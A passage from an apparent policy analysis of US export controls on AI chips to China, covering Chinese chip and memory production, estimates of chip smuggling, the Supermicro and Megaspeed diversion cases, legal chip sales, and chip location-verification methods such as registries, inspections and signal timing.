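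A gradual decline therefore seems more likely than a sudden stop, with lithography affected most. That would still be a serious loss for a country that can't replace the machines. But the threat weakens with time, because Chinese firms can use each year to train engineers, copy parts and build stockpiles.

The United States also can't easily carry out this threat alone, because the engineers and spare parts are mostly Dutch and Japanese. In August 2024 the Dutch government reportedly planned to let ASML's licences to service its best DUV machines in China lapse (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in*). Yet McGuire found allied firms still working inside SMIC and Huawei factories in November 2025. Members of Congress responded in April 2026 with the MATCH Act, a bill that would give allies 150 days to adopt the American rules, including those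 on servicing, before the United States imposed them through the foreign direct product rule.

The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November 2026, citing sovereignty and the risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) still described the bill as a proposal on 27 November. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that an abrupt end to ASML's sales or service would cut output at China's two big memory makers and raise prices for everyone. A 150-day warning would leave plenty of time to stockpile parts.

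### How much China can make

Estimates of Chinese AI chip production vary a lot, but even the high ones are far below US production. In October 2025, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 Blackwell chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. The US figure consists mostly of American-designed chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), Senate testimony by a Hudson Institute fellow who favours tighter controls, cites these estimates.

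Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for Huawei is higher, at 1.5 million processors, or 880,000 H100e, compared with 23 million H100e from Nvidia. Patel and colleagues estimate that in 2026 Huawei could build 250,000 to 300,000 of its 910C processors if it had only Chinese-made HBM, and more than five million if memory were not a constraint.

The table below converts all of these to H100e using the chip speeds that Blablová and Rahman list. At those speeds, a B300 equals about 2.5 H100s and a 910C about 0.76. For Patel and colleagues, the table uses Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia.

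| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei, H100e | US-designed chips, H100e | Huawei as a share of US-designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, cited by Feith | 157,000–404,000 | 17.4 million | 0.9–2.3% |
| Epoch AI | 880,000 | 23 million (Nvidia only) | Under 4% |
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese memory only | 190,000–230,000 | 23 million (Nvidia only) | About 1% |
| Patel and colleagues, unlimited memory | Over 3.8 million | 23 million (Nvidia only) | About 17% |

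These figures cover Huawei alone, so China's total is somewhat higher. They also compare theoretical speeds, which probably overstates Huawei's performance because its software is less mature than Nvidia's.

The five million figure suggests that China's logic factories are no longer the main constraint, but it holds only if yields are much better than the worst reports suggest. Five million 910Cs need ten million good dies a year, and a wafer holds about 60 dies. If half work, SMIC would need about 28,000 wafers a month, less than half of the 60,000 a month of advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues expect it to have in 2026. But American Affairs reports that the number of good Ascend dies per wafer is still in single digits. At nine per wafer, SMIC would need about 93,000 wafers a month, more than it has. Nobody outside SMIC and Huawei seems to know the actual yield.

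### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies, with thousands of fine connections to the logic die next to them. Making it requires good memory dies and a way to stack them without damaging them. China's leading producer, CXMT, has only recently begun making it.

Until now Huawei has relied on stockpiled foreign HBM. BIS announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 but didn't require full compliance until 31 December, and that delay weakened the controls more than smuggling did. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent seven million stacks to China that month, out of 11.4 million it supplied in total. Including stacks from other suppliers, China obtained about 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. After the deadline, some stacks still arrived attached to non-working chips whose only purpose was to carry the memory across the border.

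That stock is now running out. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of the 1.5 million processors Huawei will make in 2026 will contain Chinese HBM. About 430,000 will use what remains of the foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025, and another 80,000 will use other smuggled stacks. The remaining 750,000 will be 950PRs, which Huawei seems to have designed around slower, more ordinary memory. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. The lower bandwidth matters less when an AI model processes a user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic, than when it generates the answer, which requires repeatedly fetching the model's weights from memory.

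In Epoch AI's model, CXMT's HBM production grows from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, which would shrink Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM from 73× to 11×. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from about 3× to 9× over the same period, because SMIC can't make denser logic dies without EUV. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would still produce about 1% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2028. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China supplied, at a cost of over $40 billion, that figure would rise only to about 11%.

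The two restrictions therefore complement each other, since memory limits how many processors can be made now and the lack of EUV machines will limit how good they are later.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

Critics of the controls think the policy is defeating its own purpose. An essay in American Affairs says that before 2022, Chinese chipmakers had little reason to buy inferior local machines when they could get the best foreign ones. The controls left them no choice, and the Chinese toolmakers AMEC and Naura gained experience in busy factories where customers report every fault, which subsidies can't easily buy. One industry insider quoted in the essay calls the result the "largest unforced technology transfer in history". The essay even argues that relaxing the controls is the only way Washington can hold back China's toolmakers.

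Good evidence supports part of this. In late 2025 Chinese officials began rejecting most plans for new factories with less than 50% domestic equipment, apparently without a written order, although they are more flexible about advanced lines. In 2023, Chinese toolmakers had only 14% of their home market, by McGuire's figures. Demand for the chips is growing too. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that orders for the 950PR exceed the number Huawei expects to make.

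Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and drones without any comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance began long before the chip rules. On this view, selling China more would subsidise its industry, not slow it down. McGuire points to the results, noting that China's best logic factories were two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three behind by late 2025.

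Feith is right that Beijing wanted its own chip industry regardless of the controls, but the controls persuaded some good factories to rely on Chinese machines, which years of government funding can fail to do. McGuire's figures don't settle whether the controls helped Chinese toolmakers, because a country can fall behind in finished chips while its toolmakers improve, and China seems to be doing both.

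The objection is weakest for lithography. SMEE, long China's main hope in the field, was due to finish its first 28-nanometre DUV machine in late 2022 but didn't deliver it to SMIC until the summer of 2025. Chinese engineers have reportedly built an EUV prototype that produces light, but they also need near-perfect mirrors, a way to keep tin from the light source off those mirrors, and machines to write the masks that hold the circuit pattern. No Chinese supplier is known to make mask-writing machines at this level. Reuters reporting discussed in an American Affairs essay suggests that an EUV machine fit for mass production won't arrive before 2030. The essay's most optimistic scenario has limited production in 2027.

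A few years may be enough for a government that wants to delay a rival, especially if it expects those years to decide who leads in AI. Epoch AI has also considered an optimistic case for China in 2030, in which memory production far exceeds most forecasts. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, which is at most about 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028 but more than half of all the AI computing capacity that manufacturers worldwide had sold by the end of 2025.

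## First buyers and resellers of AI chips

Chinese developers have trained most of their best models on foreign chips. They used Chinese chips for only two of the 22 notable Chinese models whose training hardware was public, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Yet since 2022 US officials have by default refused licences to export the fastest AI chips to China, with some exceptions, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). A Chinese company that wants such a chip can hope for an exception or look for someone who bought the chip legally elsewhere. The second route is called diversion, which means moving a legally sold chip to a buyer or country to which its sale is restricted.

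### A server's route to its user

Suppose Nvidia sells eight chips to an American server maker. The server maker builds them into a server and sells it to a distributor in Singapore, which sells it to a data-centre company in Malaysia. That company either rents the server out or resells it.

US rules require any firm that exports or re-exports an AI server to find out where it is going, who will use it and where the user's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A Chinese parent triggers the licence requirement even if the user is in Malaysia.

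| Handover | What the seller must establish | What the seller typically learns about the end user |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia to server maker | Little, if both are in the United States, because no export has happened yet | Often nothing |
| Server maker to distributor | Destination, end user and the end user's parent | A name that the distributor supplies |
| Distributor to data-centre company | The same, if the server crosses a border | A company name and a delivery address |
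| Data-centre company to end user | The same for a resale abroad, much less for a rental | Who the real customer is |

Sellers usually lose track of the end user at the second and third handovers, where they rely on what the buyer declares. The last company in the chain knows who the end user is, but if it is diverting servers, it has the most reason to hide this. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* describes Nvidia, which expected to sell more than six million chips in 2025, as several steps removed from the people who use them.

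Smugglers exploit this distance with fairly simple methods. According to CNAS, most of the Chinese sellers whom reporters interviewed said they used several distributors and foreign shell companies, and some shipments were labelled as tea or toys. Nvidia inspects some large installations, but not always to find out who owns them. One broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff, who wanted to check that the equipment was properly installed.

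CNAS proposes that sellers notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. Malaysia has adopted a version of this idea, and since July 2025 has required anyone sending American AI chips out of the country to give the authorities 30 days' notice (Szkutak, 2025, *Malaysia will require trade permits for U.S. AI chips*). Smugglers will probably not file the notice, but prosecutors can then charge them with failing to file, which is simple to prove.

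### Estimating how many chips reach China

The most detailed public estimate of the number of chips smuggled to China is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). It starts from the observation that every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain somewhere and reach a buyer in China, so counting at either end should give about the same total.

To estimate how many AI chips were diverted to China in 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and press investigations, excluding attempts known to have failed. These allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI then adjusted the figure down for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, and up for undetected smuggling.

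Epoch AI estimated resale by multiplying the number of vendors in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so vendors can advertise and reporters can find them. Epoch AI assumed that there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It set a higher ceiling on sales for April to July 2025, when one seller reportedly sold almost $400 million worth. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors and scaled up the total to include the rest.

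| Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling through 2025 | Median, H100e | 90% interval, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

At the combined median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's computing capacity but only 3% of the world's. At the upper end of the interval, they would make up more than half of China's. These shares exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice that is generally legal.

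Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25% of diverted capacity has been detected, with a 90% interval of 10–80% (a note to the estimate gives 10–60%). Nobody has measured this rate for chips. Epoch AI drew partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, where about 25% and 33% of offences are detected, and reasoned that catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments.

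The estimated total depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. If the total is 530,000 H100e and a quarter of it has been detected, the detected part is about 130,000 H100e. That same amount would imply a total of only about 160,000 H100e at a detection rate of 80%, and 1.3 million at a rate of 10%.

The combined interval also looks too narrow. Its lower end, 290,000, is higher than the lower end of either method alone, because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two, and averaging tends to cancel out extremes. That is reasonable if the two methods have independent errors, but they rely on some of the same cases and news reports. If those reports are exaggerated, both counts will be too high.

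Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for 89% of the H100e in the diversion allegations, or about 252,000 of 282,000.

### Do other counts agree?

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It simulated two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and re-export them. In the second, a working cloud provider serves as a front, placing large orders and re-exporting some of the chips. This second route closely resembles the later allegations about Megaspeed. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The listings that gave stock figures implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers these figures patchy and probably unreliable.

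ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 total 452,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. This is the sum of CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, with each counted as one H100, and a simulated 312,000 H100e for 2025. The 2025 figure was 240,000 before prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges, which raised it by 30%.

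Epoch AI converts CNAS's estimate of chips smuggled in 2024 to only 103,000 H100 equivalents because it believes many were older A100s. Using that conversion would cut ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and a Blackwell B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

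The three estimates are only partly independent. ChinaTalk builds on CNAS's figure, Epoch AI's resale model uses CNAS's assumptions about vendors, and all three depend heavily on the same few newspaper investigations. Their agreement shows that the reporting supports a figure in the hundreds of thousands, but it doesn't show whether the reporting is representative.

Official documents provide firmer evidence but cover far fewer chips. C4ADS, a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) reports that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. The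 report also identifies 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, those shipments contained perhaps 500 chips. Together with the university purchases, that is about a thousandth of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the problem because they include only chips explicitly named in a document. They are good evidence that the routes exist and that some buyers are close to the Chinese state, but they provide almost no evidence about volume.

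Trade statistics cover large volumes of servers but don't show where they end up. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, compared with $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Some of these machines may have gone on to China. But companies were also building large data centres in Malaysia, and buyers had a reason to hurry because a new US export rule was about to take effect. Finding missing servers requires comparing the imports with the servers installed in the data centres.

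### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with the American server maker Super Micro Computer with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology to China (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The three were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023.

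The alleged method depended on a Southeast Asian buyer that prosecutors call Company-1. They say it ordered far more servers than it could store or use, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. The indictment gives more detail about only $510 million worth of servers, which allegedly reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI therefore treats the amount diverted as between half and all of the $2.5 billion total.

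Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. The plea is strong evidence that there was a scheme, but it doesn't prove that Liaw or Chang is guilty or that all $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China.

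Liaw has pleaded not guilty. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence.

Patel also describes surveillance footage that allegedly shows Sun and another person loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on dummy servers, so that inspectors would mistake these for the real machines. If so, an inspector who counts boxes and reads labels can fail to notice that the chips are in another country. This is one reason for the interest in chips with built-in location verification.

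Prosecutors widened the case on 8 December. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announces charges against Shuwei Shao for conspiring with Liaw, Chang and others, and alleges that the defendants diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. By then, one defendant had pleaded guilty and no trial had taken place.

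### Megaspeed and what Nvidia knew

Megaspeed is a cloud company based in Singapore. Kondi cites press reports that the company was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion worth by 2025. According to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, these imports contained at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000.

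The missing 50,000 may be in China, but they could also have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia had not recorded. Epoch AI says it is possible that none were diverted. Kondi adds that the company's ultimate owners, hidden behind other firms, may have ties to China. Such ties would be a reason for closer checks, but not evidence of smuggling.

The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, as Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reported in November. The Associated Press' *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) calls the December indictment the Trump administration's most definitive allegation so far that Megaspeed facilitated smuggling. The indictment charges three individuals but not Megaspeed itself.

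The indictment may also affect the estimates. In April, Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and Company-1 as separate companies with different suppliers. If some of the diverted Supermicro servers were for Megaspeed's customers, the two largest entries in its database may partly overlap.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified about all this to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, five days before prosecutors announced the new charges. He agreed that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. He also denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

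Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said inspections of Megaspeed's data centres had left the impression that the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public by saying earlier that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. Huang replied that this was not a lie. Senators also asked about his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He denied giving her any confidential information.

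This defence rests on what Nvidia believed, and a company several sales away from the end user can be honestly mistaken about where its chips go. It is therefore a fairly weak defence of the system, even if it is a good one for Huang. Nvidia earns as much from a diverted chip as from any other, so it has little commercial reason to look harder than the law requires. It did look into Megaspeed, and by mid-2025 it had learned enough to stop selling to the company. The main question now is how much it knew before then. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the letters in which the Commerce Department may have warned Nvidia. The committee has also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

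Huang also told the committee that no company can stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has created the post of chief compliance officer and introduced software, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggled chips. But refusing further orders worked much faster than legal action. The criminal investigation was still going on more than a year after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed.

### Selling to China legally

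A government can also let China buy certain chips. American policy on this has changed several times, and each time Nvidia has adapted its products to the new limit.

The October 2022 rules restricted chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but roughly the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before BIS restricted those chips too a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but plenty of memory bandwidth. It is therefore very good for running finished models but poor for training them.

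Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, worth almost $18 billion, before the US government imposed a licence requirement in April 2025. Those chips have the arithmetic performance of only about 220,000 H100s, so buyers paid roughly $80,000 per H100 equivalent (H100e). A smuggled H100 cost about $50,000 in the $120 million order, which made it cheaper for a company that wanted to train models. For serving users, the H20 was probably the better purchase, and it came with no legal risk.

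The restriction on the H20 seems to have pushed some buyers towards smugglers. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion worth of banned chips reached China between April and July 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100e. Nvidia's H20 sales over the five quarters before the restriction also averaged about 44,000 H100e a quarter. The match is partly a coincidence, because smugglers would have brought in some of those chips anyway and Blackwell chips had just become widely available. Still, it suggests that grey-market sellers could supply about as much arithmetic capacity at short notice as Nvidia's H20 sales had.

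Washington lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, but China then limited imports of the chip, so the trade did not recover. The same could happen with the H200, a much more powerful chip. According to a photo caption in Fortune (2026) in May, Nvidia was starting up H200 production for customers in China. But ChinaTalk left H200 orders out of its count because they were unconfirmed and held up by regulators. In April, Epoch AI was unsure how much the looser rules would increase shipments.

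If large deliveries follow, they could easily exceed smuggling. ByteDance hoped to spend $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026, which would buy 350,000 H200s at $40,000 each, or 560,000 at $25,000, roughly the maker's price for an H100 in several smuggling cases. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so at the lower price, one company's legal purchases would nearly equal Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

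Legal sales give a government better information than smuggling does. ChinaTalk is most confident about its figure for legal purchases, 460,000 H100 equivalents, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Officials can also attach conditions to a licence or refuse the next one. Whether these advantages justify the extra computing capacity China would gain depends on how much smuggling the legal sales would replace. China's total capacity would stay the same only if they replaced nearly all of it.

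### Chinese companies outside China

A Chinese company might also set up a subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia and have it buy the chips. The licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent has covered such purchases since November 2023.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited chip exports to most of the world and moved the parent-company requirement to a different part of the regulations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally replace it. Compliance staff at distributors and server makers began asking whether the older parent-company requirement had lapsed too.

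An anonymous memo circulated in Washington on 29 May 2026, claiming that Chinese companies abroad could now buy the best chips freely. Two days later, BIS issued guidance that the licence requirement had always applied and still did, as Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that officials privately disagreed about whether their policy had left a gap.

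The text of the 2023 rule supports BIS's reading. But the rule was a weak control during the year when sellers doubted it, whatever a court later decides. Some subsidiaries reportedly obtained chips in this period, and their suppliers may face penalties for sales going back to November 2023. The guidance also concerns who buys chips, so it leaves open much of what a Chinese company can do by renting them.

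### Has the control failed?

Critics who think the control has failed can point to how quickly and easily chips are smuggled. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell chips in large numbers around the start of 2025, and prosecutors say diverted B200s were on their way to China by April. Chinese resellers and start-ups told reporters that banned chips were easy to get. According to the headline of a September 2024 Financial Times report cited by CNAS, Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. That is evidence against a severe shortage, though rental prices also depend on electricity costs and demand.

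On the other reading, the control works like a tax, raising the price of banned chips. The Economist reported a markup of 30–50% in 2025, and Epoch AI puts resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price. One broker sold about $50 million worth of H100s for over $103 million, while another sold $180 million worth for $230 million, a markup of only 28%. At a 30% markup, a fixed budget buys 23% fewer chips, and at 100% it buys half as many.

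Smuggled chips cost a lot in total, but a rich country can afford them. Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025 add up to about 450,000 smuggled chips. At about $31,000 each, the average in the Supermicro case, they would have cost about $14 billion without a markup. Markups of 30–100% would add $4–14 billion over the two years, which China's largest technology companies could pay if they had to.

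Scale is probably a more serious obstacle than price to training a leading model on smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing capacity of all smuggled chips is less than 40% of its estimate of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, and the smuggled chips are spread across many buyers. Vendors told reporters about orders of 200 or 300 chips, and occasionally thousands, far fewer than it takes to train a leading model. Owners also can't get support from Nvidia, and ChinaTalk is unsure how well other engineers can repair a large cluster. The Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations weaken the argument about scale, because a channel that moves tens of thousands of chips could supply a single large site.

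The number of chips smuggled also depends on enforcement, and for most of this period the US government spent very little on it. CNAS reported in 2025 that BIS had a total annual budget of $191 million and that its enforcement budget had shrunk in real terms since it took on the Russia sanctions and the AI chip rules. Export enforcement received $55 million a year, while smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for the agency in 2026. CNAS argues that the increase would pay for itself, since several cases from 2024 could each have led to a fine of more than $200 million.

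If the goal is to help a government delay a rival, the second reading fits the evidence better, though imperfectly. By Epoch AI's figures, smuggling added roughly 50% to the capacity that China bought legally or made itself. But China still had far less than the United States, and the demand for legal chips suggests that its companies would have bought many more if they could. If the goal is to prevent a single dangerous training run, the control has already failed, provided that Barnett's threshold of 100,000 H100s is right and someone can bring enough smuggled chips together.

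Better enforcement could probably reduce chip diversion substantially. If most diverted capacity went through a few very large buyers, BIS could start by checking whether companies that order billions of dollars' worth of servers have data centers to run them in. This view of enforcement may be too hopeful, because large schemes are easier to discover than small ones, so the known cases may make the trade look more concentrated than it is.

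## Controls that stay with a chip after it is sold

Once sold, an AI chip normally works the same regardless of who owns it or which country it is in, so a smuggled chip computes as well as a legal one. Chip designers and governments have several ideas for changing this. Most would only show where a chip is or who holds it, but a licence that the chip has to renew would let someone stop it from working.

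### A registry of owners

A chip registry would list every advanced chip by serial number, with its owner and location. Owners would update the entry whenever they sold or moved the chip, as car owners in many countries do for their cars. The registry would contain only what people declare to the agency that runs it, so an entry would not prove who owns a chip or where it is. A smuggler could leave a chip registered at a warehouse in Malaysia after sending it to Shenzhen.

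A registry is still useful because inspectors can compare the results of other checks against it. An inspector who counts 800 chips in a building can tell that 200 are unaccounted for if the registry lists 1,000 there. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore suggests combining location checks with a central registry.

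*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry with a chain of custody, an unbroken record of everyone who has held a chip since it left the factory. The aim is to let governments halt large training runs anywhere in the world. This is harder than enforcing export rules, because an export registry can begin with next year's shipments, while a worldwide halt must also cover the chips that owners already have. To cover those chips, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes starting with owners' reports, checking them through inspections, and monitoring each chip from then on.

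### Inspecting the machines

Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and compare them with the seller's records. According to Scher and Thiergart, countries could start doing this immediately, and could install cameras to check that no chips leave between visits. The main obstacle is that a foreign government has to let the inspectors in. An inspection proves that the chips were there that day, but not what they were computing or where they will be next month.

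The inspectors also need to test whether the machines are real, because a company could install dummy servers, as alleged in the Supermicro case. They can test a random sample instead of every chip. If dummies had replaced 10% of the chips at a large site, a random sample of 30 would include at least one dummy about 96% of the time. If dummies had replaced only 1%, the same sample would include one just 26% of the time, and inspectors would have to test about 300 chips to have a 95% chance of finding one. Sampling is therefore good for detecting a company that resells much of its stock but poor for detecting small thefts.

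Surprise also matters in on-site audits. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require checks on exported AI chips, lists "periodic" on-site audits as one acceptable method. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that a company with enough warning can move incriminating machines before the auditors arrive, and points out that nuclear inspectors also make visits at random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound.

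Investigators can also track shipments. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities secretly put location trackers in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted. A tracker in a box can expose a smuggling route, but it can't locate the server once someone has thrown the box away.

### Timing a signal

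Another approach estimates how far away a chip is from how quickly it answers a message. A typical check has three steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret stored inside the chip that no other chip should have.
3. The server verifies the signature and measures how long the answer took.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if a round trip between a server and a chip takes t milliseconds, the chip is within about 100t km of the server. The table applies this to a server in Singapore, which is almost 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, and about 2,600 km from Shenzhen.

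| Round trip | Chip is within | Where it could be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | Singapore, or nearby parts of Malaysia and Indonesia |
| 5 ms | 500 km | A larger part of the same three countries, but not China |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km | Most of Southeast Asia, or southern China |

The response time gives only a maximum distance, so the chip could be anywhere within a circle around the server. Cables take detours, routers delay messages and the chip takes time to sign its reply, so a chip 50 km away might easily take 5 milliseconds to answer. Using several servers narrows the location to the area where their circles overlap, which may be enough to identify the country but not the building.

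A fast answer is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, because someone with a chip in Shenzhen can't make its answer reach Singapore in 5 milliseconds. They can delay the answer, though, so a slow one proves very little. Assuming that signals travel 200 km per millisecond slightly understates how far away a chip could be, because radio signals travel at nearly 300. A cautious regulator could allow 150 km for each millisecond of the round trip, which would still put a chip that answers in 5 milliseconds within 750 km.

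The servers have to be fairly close to the chips. Hanoi, for example, is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a chip that responds to a server there in 3 milliseconds could still be in China.

The chip designer, a government or an independent company could run the servers and see the results, which would show only roughly where a chip is. Scher and Thiergart consider this an advantage over inspections, which require physical access. They identify protecting the chip's private key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. A chip that never goes online doesn't respond, so the regulator can't tell whether it is broken, in storage or in China.

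IAPS acknowledges that timing is much less precise than satellite positioning, but considers it harder to fake. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also favoured timing in a recent comparison. Co-author Jacob Feldgoise explains in an interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), that they asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and signal timing passed. Satellite positioning, video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software were not secure enough.

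The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two methods that had passed. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario, though this result depends on the simulation's assumptions about costs and cheating. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads. He says nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

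### What Nvidia's software reports

Nvidia already sells chips with software that can check their location. In 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service intended mainly to help data-centre operators find faults. The operator installs a small program on each server. According to Nvidia, the program measures power use, temperature, workload, memory errors and network health, and sends the results to Nvidia's cloud service, where the operator can view them. The program can't change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can check what it collects.

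Fleet Intelligence also checks that a chip is genuine and that its built-in software has not been altered, a process called attestation. The chip signs measurements of its own state, and a separate Nvidia service compares them with the expected values. Fleet Intelligence runs this test daily or on demand. It works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H20.

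Nvidia's software uses signal delay to estimate a chip's location. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* describes this as about as accurate as estimates based on internet addresses, which usually give the right country but not always the right city. Wccftech likewise reports that the service is meant to show which country a chip is operating in.

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an opt-in service, but it has since become less optional. By 6 November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to register with it to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. This requirement is a condition of doing business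 with Nvidia, not a legal duty, and it doesn't apply to American cloud companies or to foreign firms that use their own chips.

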